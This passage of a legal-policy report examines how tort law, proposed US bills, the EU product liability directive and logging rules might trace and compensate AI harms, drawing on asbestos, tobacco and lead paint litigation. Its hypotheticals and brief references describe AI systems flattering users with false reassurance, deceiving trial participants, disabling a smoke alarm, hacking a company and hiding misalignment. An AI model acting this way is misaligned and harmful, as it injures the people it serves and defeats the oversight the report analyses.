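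In early cigarette lawsuits, courts held companies liable only for risks they could have foreseen, and plaintiffs had no evidence of what the companies knew. From 1966, Congress required a health warning on every pack, which ended up helping the companies. They still denied that smoking was dangerous, but they could also argue that smokers had knowingly accepted the risk, and jurors tended to blame the smoker.

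The tobacco companies also made suing them very expensive. Rose Cipollone, who was dying of lung cancer, sued in 1983. A jury awarded her family $400,000 in 1988, four years after her death, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. In 1992 the US Supreme Court allowed some of the claims to continue, but the family's lawyers dropped the case five months later. By then they had spent about $3.5 million in expenses and working time, almost nine times the overturned award. The industry had spent at least $75 million, which makes sense as a warning to other lawyers but not as a defense against a single $400,000 claim.

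The deadlock broke in 1994. In February, the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote of mounting evidence that nicotine was addictive and that companies controlled its level in cigarettes. He relied mainly on a document that had emerged in the Cipollone case, so the failed suit helped later plaintiffs. The same year, an anonymous whistleblower copied a few thousand pages of internal documents from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. UCSF's *Litigation Documents* recounts that someone using the name "Mr. Butts" sent one set to a professor at the university, and that the university defeated the company's attempt to get it back. The papers showed that the company had studied nicotine for years and had told the public something different from what it believed.

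Also in 1994, Mississippi and Minnesota sued for the cost of treating smokers, and Florida and Texas followed over the next two years. The industry's best argument with juries, that smokers had chosen to smoke, was much weaker against a state. A state could also use statistics about all its patients instead of proving what had made one person ill. By November 1998 the companies had settled with every state, and the U.S. Surgeon General puts the total at $246 billion over 25 years.

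Individual smokers took longer to win. The first clear win after *Cipollone* came in 1995, when a California jury awarded $2 million to a man who had smoked Kent cigarettes in the 1950s. According to the U.S. Surgeon General, Kents then had asbestos filters and the man had mesothelioma. Even this tobacco case therefore depended on asbestos's signature disease. His award survived its last appeal in 1998, but the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), in its *Tobacco Litigation Case Summaries*, counts a later verdict as the first that a tobacco defendant actually paid. Grady Carter, a lung cancer patient who had smoked Lucky Strikes since 1947, received that payment of $750,000 in 2001.

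Unlike the asbestos manufacturers, the big tobacco companies remained solvent, partly because they could charge their customers for the settlements. Philip Morris raised its wholesale prices by 10 percent in one year to cover its settlements with the first four states. A stock analyst estimated that the increase reduced consumption of its cigarettes by nearly 3 percent, so liability reduced smoking somewhat, even though smokers paid much of the cost.

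### Lead paint and the unknown manufacturer

A blood test can show that a child has lead poisoning, but not whose paint the child swallowed. An old house may have a dozen layers of paint from different decades, and several companies made the white lead pigment in them. In 1987, Monica Santiago brought one of the first suits against the pigment makers. A federal appeals court ruled against her in 1993 because she could not show which company's lead was on the walls of her family's Boston house, which dated from 1917, or when the lead was applied.

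Wisconsin's highest court tried to remove this obstacle in *Thomas v. Mallett* (2005), using a theory related to market-share liability from the DES cases. The court let Steven Thomas, who had suffered lead poisoning as a small child in Milwaukee, sue the pigment makers without knowing which of them had supplied the lead in his homes. Each company would then have to prove that its product could not have been there. But Thomas still had to prove the rest of his case, and in 2007 a jury found for the companies. Three other Wisconsin plaintiffs won $2 million each in 2019, but a federal appeals court overturned the verdict two years later. Relaxing the rule on identifying the maker was not enough by itself to secure compensation in these cases.

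Governments tried a different theory, public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares. It lets a government seek to have a danger removed without showing which product injured which child. Rhode Island sued in 1999, and in 2006 a jury found three companies liable for a cleanup that the state expected to cost about $2.4 billion. The state's supreme court reversed the verdict in 2008 because the companies no longer controlled the paint when it harmed children, and because a child's exposure at home did not, in the court's view, violate a public right.

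California's courts accepted much the same theory. In *People v. ConAgra*, which counties and cities began in 2000, the plaintiffs relied on the companies' promotion of lead paint for use inside homes. The People of the State of California's *Brief in Opposition* (2018) argues that each company's promotion was a substantial factor in creating the nuisance and that none of them had offered a factual basis for dividing the liability. When one defendant agreed to settle in 2018, the San Francisco City Attorney's *CA Cities and Counties announce settlement agreement with NL Industries* (2018) said that the others remained responsible for the rest of the judgment, whatever their share of the California market.

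In California's lead paint case, the trial judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion. In 2017 an appeals court limited the cleanup to homes built before 1951 because it found too little evidence that the companies had promoted lead paint for interior use after that, according to PBS's *Lead paint suppliers to pay $305 million to settle California lawsuit*. The companies settled for $305 million in July 2019, 27 percent of the original order. Insurance Journal's *California Settles 19-Year Old Public Nuisance Claim Against Lead Paint Makers* (2019) calls this a rare success for a public nuisance claim. The money was for cleaning up paint, so it did nothing for people the paint had already poisoned. One of the three defendants, ConAgra, is a food company that inherited the liability from a paint maker through a series of acquisitions.

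### Time limits in practice

Many state courts initially held that an asbestos worker's injury occurred when he first breathed the fibers. He then had one or two years to sue, but the disease takes 40 years to appear, so his right to sue expired decades before he fell ill. Most states later adopted the discovery rule, which greatly increased the number of people who could sue.

The discovery rule created a new problem, because the first thing a worker discovers is often harmless. Many exposed workers have pleural plaques, patches of scarring around the lungs that may never cause symptoms. RAND reports that in most states, discovering plaques started the limitations period, so a worker who waited to see whether he developed cancer might sue too late. But if he sued over the plaques, the traditional rule of one lawsuit per wrong barred him from suing again over cancer. Healthy people therefore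 had a strong reason to sue at once. By the late 1990s, more than 90 percent of new claims each year were for conditions other than cancer, and most of those claimants were apparently not yet impaired.

States addressed this problem in several ways. Many allowed a second suit if a cancer appeared later. California did not start the filing period until the disease affected a worker's ability to do his job. Some courts set up inactive dockets, where a claimant could file in time and then wait to see whether the condition got worse.

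Carter's case shows that a small difference in dates can decide a case under the discovery rule. Florida's limit was four years, and he sued in February 1995, almost exactly four years after doctors diagnosed his cancer. An appeals court threw out his award in 1998 because it thought he should have known of his illness slightly earlier. The state's supreme court decided that he had sued in time and restored the award, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Florida Court Upholds Smoker's Award*.

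Florida later made suing much easier for other smokers. A class action, *Engle*, had produced a $145 billion punitive award in 2000. In 2006 the state's supreme court cancelled the award and broke up the class, but UCSF notes that it waived the time limit for former members to sue individually. They could also rely on the first jury's findings that cigarettes were addictive and caused 20 diseases, so each smoker did not have to prove general causation again. About 8,000 cases followed, according to HHS's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*, and plaintiffs won 71 of the first 105 trials.

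Public authorities in California had less trouble with filing deadlines because a public nuisance does not become legal with time under state law. The nuisance continued as long as the lead remained on the walls.

The plaques problem could easily recur with AI. Suppose a hospital learns that a coding assistant wrote weak encryption into its software, but no thief has yet exploited it. The cost of replacing the code might start the limitation period, and a theft might happen after that period ends. The hospital would have to sue early over a modest expense or risk losing its claim for the serious loss from a later theft.

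### What a late payment deters

The long delays weaken deterrence even if every victim is eventually paid in full. At a discount rate of *r*, a payment due in *T* years costs a company only

*(1 + r)⁻ᵀ*

of its face value today. At 5 percent a year, one dollar in 40 years costs 14 cents now. If the company will also be bankrupt by then and pay only 5 cents on the dollar, as the Manville trust did, the cost falls to less than a cent. In Shavell's terms, a company that is certain to face suit over $100 million of harm would take the care that is right for about $700,000. A payment due in two years would cost 91 cents on the dollar.

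Late liability can still change what companies do next. The U.S. Surgeon General credits asbestos suits with effectively ending the production and use of asbestos in the United States, and tobacco companies' settlements with the states restricted their advertising. But the harm already in progress continued. American use of asbestos fell from the mid-1970s, while a 1982 projection showed mesothelioma deaths rising until 2000–2004.

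### The same variables for AI

| | Asbestos | Tobacco | Lead paint | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature injury | Mesothelioma | No, but a very high relative risk | Blood test detects lead, not its source | Usually none |
| Identifiable maker | Often several per worker | Yes, from the brand | Almost never | Usually for a chatbot, often not for AI-written code |
| Latency | About 40 years | Decades | Decades from sale, often short from exposure | Days to months in known cases |
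| Internal documents | In court from the 1970s | Mostly secret until 1994 | Old advertisements and trade records | Abundant, mostly held by developers |
| Public plaintiff | Not important | Decisive | Decisive | Since June 2026 |

AI cases have moved faster than those over tobacco, asbestos and lead paint. Sewell Setzer died in February 2024, and Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with his mother 23 months later. Hugging Face learned within two weeks who had attacked it. If every AI harm came to light this quickly, the discounting of future liability would hardly matter.

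These cases are fast partly because they are the ones people noticed, and the historical comparison has the same bias. Asbestos, tobacco and lead paint are famous because researchers eventually linked them to disease and lawyers won in court. A product that slightly raised the rate of a common illness, and that nobody studied, would not appear in any history of litigation. The three cases show that latent harm can lead to payment, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

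Weak encryption written by AI coding assistants is most like lead paint. It stays in place long after the sale, several suppliers may have contributed to it, and the eventual victim probably has no record of which assistant wrote which line. However, code can contain something like a signature injury, which identifies its likely cause. If one model makes the same unusual mistake in thousands of programs, and human programmers and other models almost never do, the mistake is evidence that the model wrote the code, much as mesothelioma is evidence of asbestos exposure.

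A flattering chatbot is more like a cigarette. Users know which company supplied it, chose to use it and often enjoy it, and the company can say that a notice warned them about mistakes. Smokers lost their lawsuits for decades even though the relative risk for smoking and lung cancer is about 10. Chatbot users may have far weaker evidence of causation, since the relative risk in the earlier example of a mental health crisis was 1.5.

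Developers replace AI models quickly, which can make evidence about them outdated. Cigarettes changed slowly enough that evidence about smokers in one decade was useful in the next. If a study of a chatbot takes three years, the developer may already have withdrawn that version and can argue that the current one is different. But a developer can also switch off a bad model in a day, while lead paint stays on the wall until someone removes it. Withdrawing the model limits the damage unless the new one has the same disposition.

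Written records are AI plaintiffs' greatest advantage, but they are less useful in cases of hidden misalignment. The tobacco documents were so damaging because they showed that the companies had studied the danger and lied about it. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that the ChatGPT plaintiffs will look for similar evidence in OpenAI's safety evaluations and internal discussions. But no such evidence will exist for a disposition that the developer never detected.

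### Is this AI's "Big Tobacco moment"?

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. A week later, Stan (2026) argued in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that the legal strategy once used against tobacco was now moving to chatbots. Stan counted more than 20 suits pending against OpenAI. Senator Ed Markey had used the phrase "Big Tobacco moment" about social media in March.

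AI litigation resembles tobacco litigation in the mid-1990s in that the number of suits is growing quickly, plaintiffs are pooling their work, and a state has joined in. The coordinated ChatGPT cases in San Francisco nearly tripled in ten months, from 12 to 33. R.J. Reynolds reported a similar rate of growth, from 68 pending cases in July 1995 to 203 a year later, although there are far fewer ChatGPT cases. AI plaintiffs reached this stage within about four years of ChatGPT's release, while smokers took 40 years from their first suit.

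But the comparison fits 1994 better than 1998. No court has yet decided whether ChatGPT is defective, and no leak comparable to Brown & Williamson's has surfaced. More importantly, the states suing tobacco companies could rely on decades of research into how much disease smoking caused, and on hospital bills for treating it. Florida's complaint alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide. These alleged harms are traceable because each has a date and known victims. OpenAI could pay billions of dollars over them even if nobody measured the smaller harms spread across its other users. A settlement that also covered those smaller harms would need an estimate of how much illness or financial loss chatbots cause across a population, and nobody has produced one.

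## Does strict liability, or a presumption of causation, close the gap?

If the law required less proof, claimants would not need to know how much illness chatbots cause across a population. Lawmakers can drop an element of the claim or make the company disprove it. Most American proposals would drop or soften the fault requirement. A new EU directive also lets courts presume causation, which comes closer to addressing the difficulty victims of hidden misalignment face.

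### Treating frontier AI like dynamite

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil complains that courts ask only narrow questions in negligence cases. If a driver hits a pedestrian with an SUV, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, a court would ask whether an AI developer had done the usual safety testing, but probably not whether it should have released a system that nobody fully understands. A developer that took the standard precautions would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew that its safeguards were unlikely to hold.

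Weil wants courts to treat developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) as an abnormally dangerous activity. Under the Third Restatement, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common usage. Blasting with dynamite is the usual example. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts also consider how valuable the activity is to society.

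Frontier AI arguably meets the first condition, because nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. Whether it meets the second is less clear, because only a few companies train such models but many people use them. A developer would surely cite the Restatement's comments, which treat power lines as common usage even though only utilities operate them.

Strict liability also covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity abnormally dangerous, and this limit matters more for hidden misalignment. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a nearby farm, and they killed their young. The Washington Supreme Court refused to hold the blasting company strictly liable, because the rule is justified by the danger of flying rock and shock waves. If a court called frontier AI abnormally dangerous because it might help someone attack a power grid, strict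 liability would probably not cover a user harmed by flattering advice about a rash.

Where strict liability does apply, it makes a claim easier to win but doesn't help a victim begin one. In the earlier example of five steps from harm to payment, a 50 percent chance at each step meant that about 3 percent of harms ended in payment. Suppose strict liability raised the chances at the last two steps, deciding to claim and winning, to 90 percent. The share of harms ending in payment would rise substantially, to about 10 percent, but a victim who never noticed the harm would still receive nothing.

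Strict liability could also weaken a company's incentive not to investigate, since a plaintiff would no longer need the company's own research to prove carelessness. Van der Merwe and colleagues mention strict liability as a possible remedy, along with requiring companies to investigate or treating an investigation as evidence of care. But a company would still have reason to avoid research that connects its model to particular injuries, because plaintiffs would mainly have to prove causation.

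### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, also proposes punitive damages in lawsuits over smaller harms that signal a risk of much larger catastrophes, so that developers pay for that risk. Weil argues that such catastrophes account for most of the expected harm from AI, and that the punitive damages should not require proof of malice or recklessness.

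Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, puts numbers on his example of the AI system that deceives people into joining a clinical trial. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

*0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion*,

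so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. To avoid such a windfall, Weil's paper considers paying part of the money into an AI safety fund.

On these figures, the developer pays for the full risk only if every such deployment leads to a lawsuit. If one in ten does, the developer pays an expected $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be $20 billion to make up the difference, about twice the $10 billion limit of liability insurance.

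In general, if there are *k* warning shots for every catastrophe, and a catastrophe costs *D*, each award has to average *D / k*. If a court can collect at most *M* from a company, the scheme can cover catastrophes costing up to

*D = k · M*.

Weil says in the Noema essay that if there are 1,000 warning shots per catastrophe, punitive damages can address harms up to 1,000 times the insurable maximum, but if there are only 10, they probably can't deter the most extreme risks. If the insurable maximum is $10 billion, the limit is $10 trillion with 1,000 warning shots and $100 billion with 10. The catastrophe in his own example is $1 trillion, ten times the lower limit.

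The Constitution may be a harder obstacle than the arithmetic. The punitive award in the clinical trial would be 200 times the compensation, but the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court had upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) limits how much *TXO* helps Weil. The Court held there that a jury may not punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, and explained that the potential harm in cases like *TXO* was potential harm to the plaintiff.

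This distinction could almost eliminate the award. If the $1 trillion catastrophe fell evenly on 300 million Americans, the hundred participants' share would be about $333,000, and 0.2 percent of that is less than $700. A jury can still consider the danger to other people when it judges how reprehensible the conduct was, but it would need a different justification for $2 billion. State courts and legislatures can reform punitive damages, as Weil points out, but they cannot override the constitutional limit.

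Even without these legal problems, the scheme requires an actual near miss with an identifiable victim. A system that pretended to serve its users until it could do something more ambitious would produce few near misses, perhaps none, so *k* would be lowest for the best-hidden misalignment.

### Centerpiece or gap-filler?

Van der Merwe and colleagues would give tort law a smaller role, using it to fill the gap until regulation arrives and to support regulation afterward. If they had to choose between the two for frontier AI, they would probably choose regulation. They doubt that tort law can handle harms that are hard to trace, spread over many victims or too large for any company to pay for. Judges sometimes limit "enormous" liability because it seems unfair. Lawsuits are also slow, and most settle before a court can clarify the law.

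A less familiar objection is that liability influences each company through its own estimate of its risks, so the company that most underestimates its model's danger will be the most eager to release it. A regulator can require every company to take the same precautions, including one that is sure it doesn't need them.

Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate the risks, and have to do it earlier and with less information than a jury, which considers how a particular system has already failed. He thinks strict liability is easier for courts to apply than negligence because they don't have to decide what reasonable care requires in a technical field. It also rewards developers for inventing precautions that no rule yet demands, an advantage that van der Merwe and colleagues acknowledge. Legislation could deal with the slowness of the courts because, in Weil's view, companies respond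 to the liability they expect without waiting for an award.

Weil proposes compulsory insurance to address overconfident companies, with the amount increasing with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer to cover it, or investors to provide enough capital, could not deploy the model. This would give a more cautious party a say in deployment and make the company pay for risk from the first day. Van der Merwe and colleagues see some promise in insurance, but warn that insurers usually insist on a cap and might find catastrophic AI risks impossible to insure. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 addresses a similar problem in nuclear power by limiting companies' liability and requiring them to insure up to the limit. Weil rejects it as a model for AI because it leaves the public to bear the worst outcomes, which he most wants developers to worry about.

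Weil has the stronger argument where a company expects its failures to be discovered, but his case is much weaker for hidden misalignment. If a developer never expects to face a claim over subtly bad advice, liability gives it no incentive to prevent that advice, and an insurer that expects no claims has no reason to charge for the risk. Weil accepts that tort law can't address some harms at all, such as election interference, or an accident at a company that rushed because of a competitor's open release. He would use regulation or subsidies for these gaps, so the two sides disagree less about hidden harms than their titles suggest.

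### California's bar on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers anyone who developed, modified or used the system, including a foundation-model developer, a company that fine-tuned the model and a business that deployed it.

Suppose an AI agent that manages a warehouse decides on its own to disable a smoke alarm that keeps interrupting its work, and a fire injures a worker. The developer can't escape liability by saying that the agent made the decision. But the worker still has to prove that a careless act or a defect caused the injury. The statute expressly lets the developer present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The developer could argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen an agent tampering with alarms,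 or that the fire would have injured the worker even if the alarm had sounded.

The forbidden argument, that the agent did it by itself, is hard to distinguish from the permitted one, that nobody could have predicted the agent would do it, because both rely on much the same facts. The statute seems most useful for stopping a developer from arguing that the model is an independent actor that breaks the causal chain, a theory Choi already found unpersuasive. It does not help anyone show that an AI system was involved.

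Model legislation from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would go further. It would rule out the same defense and treat the frontier developer as the manufacturer of its model unless someone else altered it substantially and unforeseeably. It would also void contracts that shift the developer's liability onto other businesses, including the indemnity clauses that can leave a deployer paying for harm from a disposition it can't correct. These provisions help a claimant who already knows that a model caused the injury.

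### Four bills in Congress

The Trump administration favors lawsuits over new safety rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law works better. Legal experts told Bloomberg that existing law may fall short. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to a company whose agent broke into a system on its own. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

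Members of Congress have proposed several changes.

| Bill | What a claimant would no longer have to prove | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act | That the developer was careless | Discussion draft, released 7 October 2026 |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | That the company intended the hacking | Announced 29 September 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | That the company intended the model's action | Outline, released 19 November 2026 |
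| AI LEAD Act | That an AI system is a product | Introduced 29 September 2025, sent to committee |

According to Targeted News Service, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. The Act comes closest to what Weil wants. It would make developers pay for harm their agents cause even if the developers had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. Hugging Face is an example of a third party, since it was not using OpenAI's agents when they attacked it. Under such a rule, Hugging Face would not have to argue about which safeguards OpenAI should have left on, but it would still have had to find out whose agents they were.

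A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would keep a requirement of fault. In Stanciuc's account, it would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes a different standard, under which developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which a developer can't do with a disposition it never detected. The law professor Paul Ohm urged the senators to adopt strict liability instead. Roll Call called the bill "upcoming" on 1 October, while Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the senators had introduced it.

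The SAFE AI Act is mainly a regulatory bill. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that the bill would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text in November. The bill's incident reports might help injured people prove causation more than its liability clause would, if the reports reached them.

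The AI LEAD Act, the oldest proposal, would classify AI systems as products, which would settle the question Judge Schulman faces in San Francisco. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous defects. Under the bill, a deployer that had modified or misused a system could be liable, but Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that a deployer could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and solvent. That would direct more lawsuits at the developer, which is able to retrain the model.

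Under all four bills, the claimant must still connect the harm to an AI system. None is law. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### What a European court may presume

Directive 2024/2853, the EU's new product liability law, deals with causation directly. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and its preamble treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service would therefore hardly arise under the directive.

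The claimant does not have to prove carelessness. If the maker of the finished product and the maker of a defective component, such as a foundation model, are both liable, the claimant can recover full damages from either. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control also counts as a manufacturer, which could include a deployer that extensively fine-tunes a model. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue the product's importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative.

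The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, so a developer might not be able to comply by handing over a file of model weights. American plaintiffs can already demand documents once they have sued, but courts in much of Europe have traditionally given claimants far less access to evidence.

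Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective if any of these is true:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

The court presumes the causal link if the claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it. The court also presumes the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows they are likely but proof remains excessively difficult despite the disclosure, especially because of technical complexity. According to the preamble, machine learning is an example of complex technology, and a claimant need not explain how an AI system's characteristics make causation hard to prove. The company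 can rebut all these presumptions.

### A late diagnosis

Suppose in 2028 a woman in Utrecht uses a chatbot marketed for checking symptoms. One company sells the app, and another trained the model inside it. She describes a mole that has changed shape and says she hopes it is nothing. Over three months the chatbot keeps telling her it probably is nothing. When she sees a doctor, the diagnosis is advanced melanoma. She still has the conversations and suspects they delayed her treatment.

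The conversations and a letter from her oncologist would probably make her claim plausible, so the court could order both companies to disclose their tests and complaints. If the developer refused to produce its tests for sycophancy, the court would presume the model was defective. If the app was legally a medical device and its maker had skipped a required safety assessment, she could rely on that violation. The malfunction provision would help less, because a reassuring answer looks like ordinary advice rather than an obvious malfunction.

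Once she has established the defect, the court would presume causation, because a late diagnosis seems typically consistent with false reassurance. The companies would then have to show, for example, that the cancer had already spread before her first conversation, or that she had canceled two earlier appointments for her own reasons.

This could reverse the result in the earlier example of the rerun conversation. That claim failed at 47 percent because nobody could be sure how the user would have responded to a different answer, but under the directive that uncertainty counts against the company.

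The presumption's effect on claims that rest on statistics is less clear. If the presumption applied to all 3,000 claimants in the earlier mental health example, the developer could answer that the chatbot probably did not cause any particular claimant's harm, since the probability for each is only 33 percent. If a court accepts that rebuttal, all the claimants lose, as they would in America. If the court demands evidence about each individual, the developer may have to pay for three times the harm it caused. The directive leaves the standard of proof to national law, so the outcome could differ between countries.

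The companies in the melanoma case have another defense. A manufacturer is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge, while the product was under its control, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This could shield developers from liability for much hidden misalignment. But the test is objective, so a developer that had never looked for sycophancy would still be liable if researchers elsewhere, including at a competitor, had published a way to detect it. Member states can also exclude the defense, within limits.

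### What the directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a hospital with weak encryption couldn't. They can claim only for death, personal injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the shoppers who each overpaid $3 would get nothing.

The directive also covers only products that a company has put on the market or into service. A model that escapes during internal testing may not meet either condition, and Hugging Face could not claim anyway because it is a company. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that several members of the European Parliament see this year's incidents as evidence of a gap in the law. Brando Benifei, a member of the Parliament, discussed the case for a renewed European approach to AI liability with her in October.

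The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, might have helped. It would have applied to fault-based claims, including claims by companies. If a claimant showed that the defendant had breached a duty of care and that the breach had probably influenced the AI system's output, the court would have presumed a causal link between the breach and the output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

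### The patient who suspects nothing

In a variant of the melanoma case, the woman sends her question through her clinic's website, and the reply carries a nurse's name. An AI system wrote the reply, and the nurse approved it along with forty others that morning. The model has the same tendency to reassure people, and the patient ends up with the same advanced cancer.

She has no conversation with a chatbot to show a court. She may think she was unlucky, or that she should have insisted on an appointment. The directive entitles her to evidence only after she has made a plausible claim against someone, and she can't make a plausible claim about a product she doesn't know exists. The presumptions don't help her either, because she would have to point to a product that might be defective. Her best chance would be to sue the clinic over the nurse's message, since the clinic's records might then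 reveal the model, but she would do that only if she blamed the nurse.

The same problem arises in an example from Van der Merwe and colleagues, in which an AI system helps a criminal steal a woman's bank login and she may never learn that AI was involved. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would not have solved this, because it would have let people ask for evidence before suing only about a specific high-risk system that they suspected of having caused damage.

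Suppose that the clinic's model delays treatment for 1,000 patients, each of whom suffers €100,000 of harm, and that 50 of them come to suspect the model. Under ordinary rules, 30 percent of those 50 might win, so 15 would be compensated. If the presumptions raised the success rate to 80 percent, 40 would be. The developer's liability would rise from €1.5 million to €4 million, out of €100 million of harm. The other 960 patients would receive nothing, including the 950 who never suspected the model.

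## Can logs and audit trails make AI harms traceable?

The patient who received false reassurance under a nurse's name could discover the AI system's role only if the clinic had kept a record of who or what wrote the message. A log is an automatic record of what a system did and when. An audit trail is a set of logs complete enough to reconstruct an event. Logs can show that an AI system was involved at all, which strict liability and a presumption of causation cannot do. But the laws that require logs cover few systems and may allow companies to delete the records after six months.

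### Working backward from an injury

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI agent to process repeat prescriptions overnight. A software vendor built the agent on another company's foundation model. A woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, receives tablets of twice her usual strength and goes to the hospital with internal bleeding. Her lawyer identifies the pharmacy from the label on the bottle and then has to work backward to find the cause of the error.

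| Field in the record | What the lawyer learns | If the field is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the agent and its operator | The vendor's agent, working for the pharmacy, changed the dose at 2:14 a.m. | The trail ends at the pharmacy, which may blame an employee |
| Tool calls (the agent's commands to other software) | The agent told the database to replace 5 mg with 10 mg | A database fault remains a possible cause |
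| Outputs | The model noted that the prescription was unclear and chose 10 mg | Nobody can tell whether the model or the vendor's software chose the dose |
| Inputs | The doctor's fax had a smudged number | The companies can blame the doctor |
| System prompt | The vendor told the agent not to call doctors at night | The vendor and the developer can blame each other |
| Model version | The developer had updated the model nine days earlier | An expert can't rerun the event on the right model |
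| Random settings | An expert can try to repeat the exact run | The expert has to rely on many runs |

Losing the agent's identity does the most damage, because the lawyer may never learn that an AI system was involved. Losing the random settings matters least, because an expert who has the other fields can still rerun the event many times and report how often the dose doubles. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, and even switching this off doesn't guarantee identical answers. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, switched it off and gave one open model the same prompt 1,000 times. They got 80 different answers, because small rounding differences depended on how many requests the server was processing together.

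The pharmacy, the vendor and the developer would each hold part of this record. Unless their logs share a reference number for each request, an expert has to match them by time, which is unreliable when the agent handles thousands of prescriptions a night. The logs also need protection against editing, since the companies that hold them may become defendants. A company could send an outsider a digital fingerprint of its logs every day, and if anyone later changed the logs, they would no longer match the fingerprint.

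*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such technical fields are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. For example, if a pharmacist approved the doubled dose, a log that recorded only her approval would make her look like the careless party. A fairer log would also record what her screen displayed and how many other approvals she gave in the same minute.

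### The European logging rules

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. These include systems used for sensitive decisions, such as hiring and credit, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events relevant to identifying risks. The article lists what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

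The appliedAI Institute notes that for other systems, the Act doesn't specify what data to record, so providers have to decide based on the system's purpose and a risk assessment. The provider of a hiring tool might conclude that it doesn't need to store the system prompt, although that field distinguished the vendor's fault from the developer's in the pharmacy example.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so it can be longer, but data protection law can override the minimum. Article 26 also requires deployers that use AI for sensitive decisions about people to tell those people, so a rejected job applicant would at least know that software had screened her. The clinic patient probably wouldn't benefit, because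 this duty doesn't extend to systems that are high-risk only as part of a regulated product.

None of these logging duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the first duties were due to start. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI used in sensitive decisions and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Cooley, a law firm, attributes the first delay mainly to the lack of finished technical standards. The amended text from the Council of the European Union (2026) also exempts systems already on the market by those dates, unless their design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore still be using an exempt hiring tool in 2035. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

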